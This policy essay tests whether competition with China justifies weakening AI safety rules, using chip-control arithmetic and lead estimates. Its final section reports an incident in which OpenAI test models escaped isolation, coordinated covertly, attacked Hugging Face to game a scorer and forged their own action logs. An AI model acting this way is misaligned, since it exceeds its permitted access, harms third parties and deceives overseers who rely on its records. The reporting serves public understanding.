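If a law forces the leader to adopt a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up wins by choosing a level just under 0.5. The world is then no safer than before, and the leader has lost. This is the competition argument in its simplest form. But a law that required a level of 0.5 or less would not put the leader at a disadvantage, and the 0.8 law would work if the lead were at least 0.48.

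The model leaves out the main subject of ChinaTalk's analysis, because its runner-up neither learns nor steals from the leader. The leader's caution therefore never slows the runner-up down. Safety measures always slow development in the model, whereas Parrack thinks that accidents can slow it more. The model also assumes that the race has a single finish. A lead of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any number of months, so Washington can't use the formula to work out how many months of testing its lead allows. The model is useful mainly for showing that a government can increase safety by reducing hostility as well as by extending its lead.

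A newer preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute also accounts for the harm from losing control of AI, which can outweigh the benefit of winning. In one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, this outcome ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips. The column also objects that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

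### What China is trying to do

Whether Chinese developers would rush to overtake the United States also depends on whether they want to be first. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, they mostly don't. In its account, Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, they accept having models one or two years behind and hope to win in applications. Few people in China believe in superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), it says, since such a lag would frighten them if they did. It names Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, as a notable exception. Here too, the essay relies mainly on personal conversations.

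The Chinese government's priorities broadly fit this account. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says that the government has strong incentives to make its chip supply self-reliant and to lower costs, and that China leads in physical AI such as robots. Xi Jinping also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI at the World AI Conference in July, as guests on the Sinica Podcast discussed. If the government expected a few months' lead in models to be decisive, it would have less reason to encourage companies to give their models away.

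The companies are more ambitious. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Matching an American model is still following, but a company that wants to match the frontier quickly would probably pass it if it could. Start-ups also have a financial reason to keep going, because, according to Mint, they make no profit and must continually release new models to raise money.

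Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a September blog post that he expects AI to take over his own specialty within a year but sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would build the same models anyway. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he also wants frontier AI to be open and cheap and doesn't trust Anthropic to control it. He speaks only for himself, but the post spread widely in China, and comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive.

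China's current behavior is therefore better evidence of fast-following than of a national drive for superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do if the United States slowed down. Following makes sense for a country short of chips, and China's leaders might choose another strategy if they caught up. Chinese developers would still have to find new methods themselves, with much less compute.

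Beijing's first public response to Anthropic's call to slow AI development was suspicious. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the proposal as a coordinated attempt to slow China's AI progress, keep investors interested and win favorable policy in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the newspaper also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and Chinese standards officials acknowledge that AI may escape human control.

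On September 25, 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. Amodei praised the incident channel in his second essay. The channel doesn't slow either country's developers, but it could give Chinese officials firsthand reports of dangerous failures. Those reports could make them more afraid of a catastrophe, which in the KU Leuven model is what would stop a follower from sprinting.

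Amodei hopes for more than a hotline, and his September essay describes four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He compares a shared speed limit on self-improvement to the Cold War's SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Unless inspectors could tell the two apart, neither government could be confident that the other had slowed down.

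## Whether regulation and compute policy are separate choices

Washington can also protect its lead by restricting China's access to chips. If that protects more of the lead than avoiding safety rules does, and with fewer drawbacks, then the fourth premise of the competition argument is false. Critics of the argument rely on a separation thesis, which holds that a government can decide whether to support safety rules independently of whether it supports measures that enlarge the compute lead.

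The Institute for Progress (IFP) values each doubling of the compute ratio at 3.25 months, which makes it possible to state the thesis as a formula. Suppose a safety rule adds a fraction *f* to American training costs, and a chip control takes away a fraction *g* of Chinese developers' compute. The lead then changes by this many months:

Δ*T* = 3.25 × [log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *g*)) − log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *f*)]

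The first term depends only on the chip control and the second only on the rule, so the rule shortens the lead by the same number of days under any chip policy. The terms cancel when *g* = *f*/(1 + *f*). Scott Alexander allows 2% of added training costs for present and future safety laws. Rules that add that much shorten the lead by about three days, and denying Chinese developers just under 2% of their compute would restore those days.

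Using the chip control without the rule would still give the country a lead three days longer than using both. But the objection that the rule isn't worth those three days is much weaker than the claim that it would make the country lose its lead.

### Who holds which combination

All four combinations of the two policies are coherent, and at least three have prominent American supporters:

| | Tight chip controls | Freer chip sales |
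|---|---|---|
| **Safety rules for developers** | Anthropic | No prominent supporter |
| **Light rules** | The White House action plan of July 2025 | David Sacks |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and campaigns for stricter export controls. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that worries mainly about AI with goals its makers didn't intend. Its *Why America Wins* likewise argues that a government that understood the stakes would make chip enforcement its highest priority, above even national defense. The group thought this would cost only a few hundred million dollars.

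The action plan combined lighter regulation with a promise to deny advanced compute to foreign adversaries. Sacks opposed safety rules, but as the White House's AI czar he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

Someone who thought hostility between the United States and China was the main danger could want both strict safety rules and free chip sales. The AI Futures Project comes close to this position when it says an administration that wants to be friendly to China should use the goodwill to negotiate an AI treaty. But it would prefer tight controls to friendliness without a treaty.

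The Trump administration approved sales of a powerful chip to China in January 2026 and restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in November, while its opposition to binding AI rules hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence that a government can change its compute policy without changing its position on regulation.

### Comparing the two levers

In the autumn of 2025, the US government was considering whether to allow sales to China of the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the performance of the flagship B300 at about half the price. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026 under different policies. It measured compute as the number of B300s that would provide the same processing power.

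By this count, American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. The United States would get three-quarters of the American chips, or about 5.17 million, and its partners would get the rest. With no sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China. If smugglers took 4% of American output, China's total would rise to about 443,000 and the ratio would fall to 11.7, or to 11.2 if manufacturers couldn't make extra chips to replace the smuggled ones.

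Alexander relayed these projections in Astral Codex Ten as 31 to 1 without smuggling, 10 to 1 with it, and about 2 to 1 if Washington allowed sales. His second figure is slightly low. The third matches IFP's middle scenario, in which China buys 45% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make. If China bought only 26%, its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, the United States would still add three to four times as much compute as China.

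The last column of this table applies the value of 3.25 months per doubling to IFP's ratios:

| Policy for 2026 | American compute added, relative to China's | Implied lead before copying |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 times | 16 months |
| No sales, some smuggling | 11.2 to 11.7 times | 11 months |
| B30A sales, cautious scenario | 3.3 to 4.0 times | 6 to 6.5 months |
| B30A sales, middle scenario | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 2.5 to 4 months |
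| All American chip companies sell freely | 0.9 to 1.6 times | China slightly ahead, to 2 months |

Moving from the second row to the fourth would set the United States back seven to nine months, at least 80 times as much as a 2% rise in training costs would. Alexander's claim that unrestricted chip sales would be "orders of magnitude worse" than any safety regulation is therefore about right for the laws that states have passed, but wrong for a law that stopped research, since an eight-month halt would set the country back about as much as the chip sales would.

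The table's figures in months are based on new chips rather than all the chips in use, so they are too high or too low for any one year. But new chips soon make up most of the total. IFP expected Nvidia alone to produce 4.34 million B300-equivalents in 2026, more than all the Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2025.

IFP campaigns for tighter controls, so its assumptions need checking. Its 4% figure for smuggling comes from a single estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024. If smugglers took the same share in 2025, the two-year total would equal about 700,000 H100s, Nvidia's best chip of 2022. Epoch AI independently estimated smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of all China's compute. Epoch's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the two estimates may agree partly by luck.

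### Chip sales in practice

None of IFP's scenarios came true as written. The administration refused to allow sales of the B30A in November 2025. It had already approved limited sales of the H20, a much weaker chip, but Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying it.

The larger test was the H200, Nvidia's best chip of the generation before the B300. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that unlimited sales would cut the American advantage in new compute from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. The ranges are wide mainly because newer chips can calculate with less precise, four-bit numbers, and nobody knew how much developers would use them that way. Chinese developers could have used H200s to build training clusters that matched American ones, at about 50% higher cost.

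Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, then set conditions for these sales in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers. Buyers need adequate security procedures, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips.

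The number of chips sold matters more than the decision to sell, as the Carnegie Endowment argued, contrasting a few hundred thousand H200s with several million. By IFP's conversion of chips into lead time, 300,000 H200s would shorten the U.S. lead by about three weeks and two million by almost four months, if smuggling stayed the same.

Beijing did more than Washington to limit the number of H200s that China bought. According to 80,000 Hours, it told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying them to protect its own chip industry. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for games and design, because these fell just under the American limits. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reported that Nvidia said in November 2026 it was "no longer shipping" the H200. The United States thus kept much of its compute lead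 in 2026 partly because China turned down chips that would have reduced it.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chip smuggling has been hard but not impossible to stop. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, though some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

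Renting chips was easier for Chinese companies than buying them because it was legal. American law stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to these companies, but it didn't stop them from using the same chips in data centers owned by others. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data for a model they planned to train on about 300 rented servers.

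The Commerce Department closed most of this gap on November 16, 2026. The new rule requires chip suppliers to get permission before selling to data centers that offer Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses. Some data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, VOA reports.

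Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026) relayed a report in August that the Commerce Department was working on such a rule.

The early effects look serious for companies that train models. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most Chinese developers' remote access, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for a Singapore company that would have served ByteDance. DeepSeek had limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free up chips for training, but it began doing so in mid-November, too early for the rule to be the only cause. The founder of a Chinese education company said in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) that companies that only build AI into their products have noticed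 very little.

IFP estimated in October that chips rented abroad could supply about a third of China's compute by the end of 2027. If Chinese developers lost that third and found no substitute, the American lead would grow by 1.9 months, enough to offset about twenty packages of rules that each added 2% to training costs. But they will find some substitutes. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that Chinese companies were already looking for data centers in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Before the rule, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese developers had reorganized around scarce compute well enough that the shortage was no longer a crisis.

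### Opposing safety rules while selling chips

Alexander argues that many opponents of AI regulation are inconsistent because they cite competition with China to oppose rules that might shorten the US lead by days, but ignore or even support chip sales that could shorten it by many months. Sacks is his main example, and 80,000 Hours makes the same complaint. Sacks said that "every month counts", yet he questioned Washington's consensus that selling AI chips abroad would harm the United States. By the 3.25-month rule, an extra 100,000 chips as powerful as the B300 would by themselves have shortened the US lead by about a month in 2026.

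Huang is open to a similar charge. He has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips, which would benefit Nvidia. Sacks's investments also drew criticism, though he says ethics officials approved them. These interests don't make either man's argument wrong, and a person can be wrong about chips and still make a good argument against regulation.

The case for selling chips to China is that it keeps China dependent on American technology. If Alibaba can buy from Nvidia, it has less reason to buy from Huawei, which then earns less money to spend on improving. Nvidia also earns more to spend on research. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), Trump officials have long believed that exporting American technology is a better way to win than restricting it. They also said that selling older chips would preserve the American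 lead in hardware.

Events since November give this reply some support. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If the training succeeds, Huawei will have gained a demanding customer and a success to show other buyers, partly because of American policy.

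But Huawei is currently limited more by manufacturing than by money from customers. It plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chips this year, the Hindustan Times reports, and could sell many more. Chinese factories lack the equipment to make good chips in large numbers, and extra orders can't quickly change that. American sales would therefore mostly add to China's chip supply rather than replace Chinese chips. Any Chinese replacements for American chips would also be weaker. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

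Beijing also doesn't seem willing to depend on American chips. Its large chip programs began years before the American controls, as Anthropic points out, and it discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200. Those decisions suggest that Chinese officials agree with Huang about what American chips would do to their industry and so won't let it happen. IFP expected them to object less to purchases once companies had bought all the chips Huawei could make. In that case, American sales would fill China's shortage without taking customers from Huawei.

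The disagreement depends partly on how soon AI will become decisive. Brookings cites an article by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who argue that the right chip policy depends on whether AI is heading quickly toward superintelligence or will level off for a long time. If it levels off, America's share of the world chip market in 2035 may matter more than a few months' lead in AI in 2027, and selling chips to China could be sensible.

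Sacks could reconcile his two positions by arguing that chip sales to China would eventually add more months to the American lead than they take away now, but nobody has published a calculation that shows this. Someone who will give up months of lead today for a better position in ten years also can't treat every month as too valuable to give up for safety. Alexander makes this point about people who want to keep the lead modest so that China doesn't panic, but it applies equally to people who want to keep China dependent.

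As a compromise, Phillips-Robins and Tan propose limiting China's total compute instead of keeping its chips a generation behind. Nvidia could then make some sales, and Washington would control total compute, which is the quantity that affects the lead. Such a limit would be hard to enforce while officials can't say within a factor of five how many chips have been smuggled.

The controls also have drawbacks. In IFP's middle scenario, China would provide 22% to 28% of American AI chip companies' revenue, and under a ban the companies would lose that revenue unless other buyers took the chips. Other buyers probably would take them at present, since Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. Damage to relations with China may be a larger drawback. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delayed action against one rental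 company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

The two policies can also interfere with each other through diplomacy. China's foreign ministry said the November rule broke understandings between the two governments, less than two months after they had agreed to talk about AI incidents. If Beijing abandoned those talks in protest, a chip control would have made AI less safe. Anthropic, however, expects China to be more willing to negotiate about safety when the United States is far ahead. It also thinks that a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate, so chip controls would make safety rules easier to pass. There is no reliable estimate of either effect.

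### Rules that change the compute lead directly

Regulation and compute policy are not separate choices when a rule determines how much compute a country has. A state that refuses permits for data centers, or won't connect them to the power grid, limits American compute whatever its reasons. If such refusals kept a quarter of the country's new chips idle, the expected American lead would shrink by about six weeks by IFP's arithmetic, far more than it shrinks under any frontier safety law now in force. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against these refusals than against safety laws, although most objections to data centers concern electricity bills, water and noise, not catastrophic risk.

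American companies could partly avoid the problem by building in other countries and using the chips remotely, as Chinese companies have done. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, would have limited this by requiring American firms to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SIA fire back at US gov's new export restrictions*. Companies refused a permit in one state would have had more difficulty making up for it abroad.

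SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to decide which developers have duties, but a developer that accepts the duties can train as large a model as it likes. The threshold would reduce compute only if the duties were so expensive that a company trained a smaller model to avoid them, and at present they cost far too little for that. A law that prohibited training above the threshold would limit compute directly, so it would be both regulation and compute policy.

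The same threshold can also help protect the US lead. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the Diffusion Rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies that wanted to host those weights in most countries would also have had to meet security standards. Nvidia attacked the rule as harmful to the American economy, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

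That act of deregulation may have helped China. The Diffusion Rule had incorporated an older requirement for a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and once officials stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters asked whether the old requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's best chips in the meantime. Tom's Hardware relayed an unconfirmed claim that they acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If that claim is true, lighter regulation has shortened the American lead more than the state safety laws have.

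Security rules for model weights barely affect compute, but they protect the models developers build with it. If the theft of a finished model would erase a seven-month lead, a security rule that delayed developers by three days would be worth the delay if it lowered the chance of theft by about 1.4 percentage points or more. SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so it may not lower the chance by even that much. Still, Alexander called it the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in force when he wrote, and he noted that nobody outside the safety movement had shown as much interest in AI cybersecurity as those within it.

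Chips that report their location would help with both safety and competition. Safety advocates want them because governments would need to know where chips are to enforce any future pause, and export officials want them to catch smugglers. Alexander guesses that location checks and outside audits together would shorten the US lead by about a day and a half. By IFP's figures, stopping only a tenth of the smuggling would lengthen it by nine days. But location checks can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip if the chip is where its owner says it is.

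The rules therefore divide as follows:

| Rule | Effect on the compute lead | Separable from compute policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Negligible | Yes |
| Safety tests and yearly audits | A few days at most | Yes |
| Hold on release | Small, through delayed revenue | Mostly |
| Security for model weights | Negligible, but protects the model lead | Yes |
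| Chip location checks | Enlarges it by reducing smuggling | No |
| Limits on data centers or their power | Shrinks it | No |
| Ceiling on training compute | Shrinks it | No |

The fourth premise is false for the separable rules, because modest improvements in chip enforcement would protect far more of the lead than repealing those rules would. The premise is more defensible for the last two rows. A law that halved American compute would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, and offsetting that would require halving Chinese developers' compute too. Rented and smuggled chips together supplied slightly less than half of Chinese developers' compute in late 2026, so even eliminating both sources would not quite be enough.

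## What a lead is worth against the harms that rules prevent

A ceiling on training compute or a halt to research could shorten the United States' lead by months, and tighter chip controls might not make up the difference. For rules like these, the competition argument depends on its fifth premise, that losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent. Testing that premise requires estimates of the lead's value and the size of the harms, and politicians who cite China seldom give either.

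### What the United States gains from being ahead

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that in late 2022 a Chinese company, perhaps Alibaba or an unknown start-up called DeepSeek, had unveiled a powerful language model while American efforts were a year or two behind. He expects this would have alarmed people, and it probably would have. Anyone who says the AI race isn't worth running should be able to explain why that news would not have alarmed them. But the example assumes a gap two or three times as long as the present one.

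Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and chains them into attacks by itself. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws that month than in all of 2025. ChinaTalk cites a forecast by the think tank IAPS that China will have a comparable model in February 2027, so the head start would be about ten months.

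This is the best concrete evidence that a lead is worth something, because defenders can use those months to repair software. But Firefox benefited because Anthropic withheld the model from the public. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, attackers would have had it as soon as defenders did.

The military case is similar, but less public evidence supports it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and a government could field a new targeting capability within weeks of getting it. Anthropic also expects better AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, which would extend a lead in AI to other technologies with military uses.

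Anthropic's other main concern is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which limits how much repression they can carry out, and AI could remove that limit. This is a good reason to keep powerful systems away from such governments, but a lead of seven months only delays their access by seven months. Censors and police also don't need the world's best model. Chinese security agencies built their surveillance system in Xinjiang with much older technology, such as facial recognition.

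A Chinese lead might also make AI itself more dangerous. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers published any safety test results in 2025. It also cites CAISI tests in which a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The value of the American lead therefore includes avoiding some of the harms that safety rules are also meant to prevent.

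### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In Anthropic's good scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped most distillation. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. American AI runs most of the world economy, and the United States and its allies use the extra time to secure their networks and set rules for the technology.

In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Beijing puts AI to work faster than Washington does, Chinese hackers get into more critical infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services across poorer countries from data centers they run.

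In the bad scenario, the United States is still ahead by about as much as it is today, yet Anthropic writes that democracies would have no security advantage over China in AI, despite having developed it first. If that is right, a lead of a few months is worth little, and most of the value comes from a lead of a year or more. Repealing the state safety laws would add a few days to the lead, so it would do almost nothing to move the country from the bad scenario to the good one. Anthropic doesn't propose repeal. It recommends chip controls, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI, all of which would also help Anthropic.

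### How long a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson think the benefits of leading are small and temporary. They argue that a superpower can win an arms race for good only by using its advantage to disable its rival permanently, whether by conquering it, destroying its research, or credibly threatening to annihilate it. If officials mean this by "winning", they should tell the public. Unless one side disables the other, the competition continues, and whoever is ahead has to keep working to stay there.

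Their main reason is that knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, competitors learned from the release alone that reasoning models worked. Speeding up can therefore help a competitor speed up too.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the same point with numbers. He notes that the best American model's lead in votes on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But percentage differences in Arena ratings mean little. Measured in months, the lead has moved up and down but has not collapsed.

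The record since 2023 fits neither side very well. No American advance has stayed exclusive for long, as Arbel and Tokson would expect. But American companies have kept making new advances, so the country has stayed ahead for more than three years.

Some technological leads have also lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short wavelengths of light to print the smallest features on chips. They explain that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody can learn from a paper, while AI advances spread through publications, public access to models, and researchers who change jobs.

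That describes models well, but not the chips that run them. Chinese manufacturers have no access to EUV machines, which Anthropic gives as a main reason they can't make advanced chips in quantity. The American compute lead is therefore one of their exceptions. It could last for many years, and it helps American companies renew a lead in models that they would otherwise lose.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI models are becoming interchangeable products that customers choose by price and convenience, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides. The much smaller revenue of China's AI companies suggests that many customers will pay for the better model. But a company that gives its model away earns little from it however many people use it, so revenue can't settle whether models are becoming interchangeable.

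### AI that improves AI

AI that does AI research is the strongest challenge to the view that leads are temporary. Anthropic expects AI models to do more and more of this research, so that the country with the most compute also finds the best methods and uses them to build even better AI researchers.

Suppose American companies are seven months ahead when their models become good enough to make research four times as fast. They then advance at four times the Chinese speed for seven months, until Chinese models reach the same level and Chinese research speeds up too. The lead is still seven months, but it now equals 28 months of progress at the original pace. In general, if automation makes research *a* times as fast, a lead of *L* months equals *aL* months of progress at the original pace.

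Arbel and Tokson reply that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems entered the cycle. In this example, entering the cycle only stops the gap from growing, and Chinese developers could close it only if American progress slowed. Arbel and Tokson give two reasons to expect a slowdown: each doubling of compute has brought a smaller return than an explosion would require, and the final limits will probably be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. But a hardware shortage would hurt China more, because its developers have much less compute.

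So self-improvement could make a short lead very valuable, at least for a while. A government whose AI is the equivalent of 28 months ahead might be able to break into its rival's systems or sabotage its research. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous, but they object that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want, so the first country to build one could lose control of it. They also think that a country about to fall permanently behind might attack before that happened, and that even very advanced AI might not neutralize China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks.

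Abiri adds that if a country builds such a system without good security, others could steal it. He is less convincing when he answers the claim that the leader's advantages compound while its safety discoveries help everyone. He cites the treaty that banned chemical weapons, which he says steered research toward defense. But an American statute wouldn't bind China the way a treaty binds the countries that join it.

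### Applications, open-weight models and public trust

Even if a lead is valuable, a lead in frontier models may not be the most important one. Anthropic considers model capability the most important front in the competition, but says China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

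China already leads in open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. Roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, are based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. That figure includes many minor experiments, so it is better evidence of developers' habits than of economic importance.

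The Chinese government also sees a diplomatic opportunity. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi stressed openness and inclusion. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interpreted this as an appeal to developing countries. One host had learned that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan build its national AI project. The hosts also noted that Kimi K3 costs more than earlier Chinese models, which could make it less attractive to poorer countries.

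If influence over standards comes from supplying the models that other people build on, China has gained much of that influence even though its best models are months behind the frontier. Lighter rules for American frontier developers would do little to change this, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models and keep the parameters private. Hedlin proposes that Washington make safer American open-weight models a national priority, which would require investment more than deregulation.

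Regulation might even help the United States adopt AI, as Dorsey argues. She cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of people thought AI needed regulation and 81% said they would be more willing to trust it if laws governed its use. At the time, only about 10% of American businesses used AI, according to Census figures she gives. Good rules could strengthen the country's position in applications if they persuaded many of the other businesses to start.

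Answers about trust don't reliably predict use, though, since a business may adopt a tool to save money even if its employees distrust it. Americans also seem to be thinking of rules other than those on frontier models. In another poll she cites, 90% of respondents thought Congress should put protecting children from chatbots ahead of helping the AI industry. A child-safety law could plausibly make parents more comfortable with AI, but a published plan for managing catastrophic risks is less likely to, since few parents will read it.

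### Would fewer safeguards make the country safer?

Abiri accepts national security as the goal and argues that dropping safeguards works against it. He calls the opposite view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. His case covers three periods:

- In the near term, AI makes deception and hacking cheap. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri wants labels that show where media came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and legal liability.
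- Within a few years, AI could help more people make biological weapons. He wants tests of powerful models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
- In the long term, developers could lose control of a system that they can't recall or repair once it is in use.

His near-term remedies mostly affect social media platforms and would hardly slow a frontier developer, so the competition argument has little force against them. A better objection to the second group is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. The best open-weight models, whose safeguards users can often remove, are only about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. If they trail by about as much in biology, an American rule against misuse might delay terrorists' access to a dangerous ability by only half a year.

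But people who value a seven-month lead over China can't call seven months of protection worthless. Defenders could use that time to develop vaccines and repair software. Some of Abiri's remedies would also work against foreign models. A company that checks DNA orders can stop a suspicious one whether the customer got advice from Claude, Kimi or a textbook.

American rules have their most direct effect on accidents inside American companies, and OpenAI had a serious one in July 2026.

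### The break-in at Hugging Face

During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then parts of Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. In its technical report, OpenAI says that a research prototype it never intended to release was mainly responsible.

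METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents (copies of models working on tasks by themselves) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

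Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assignment. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found successful forgeries, all small, in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

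METR warns that it relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to read the enormous records. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

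OpenAI had time to prevent the Hugging Face breach. The behavior first appeared in its research systems in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

No rule in force would have prevented the break-in. Trump's testing order is voluntary and covers models being prepared for release, which this prototype was not. Gottheimer's proposed 30-day review would also have missed the prototype because it wasn't headed for release. California's SB 53 was in force and covers internal use, but mostly by requiring disclosure. If OpenAI had recognized the behavior in May as a dangerous deception, it might have had to tell the state. But a company can't report a warning it overlooks, and a report alone wouldn't have fixed the controls.

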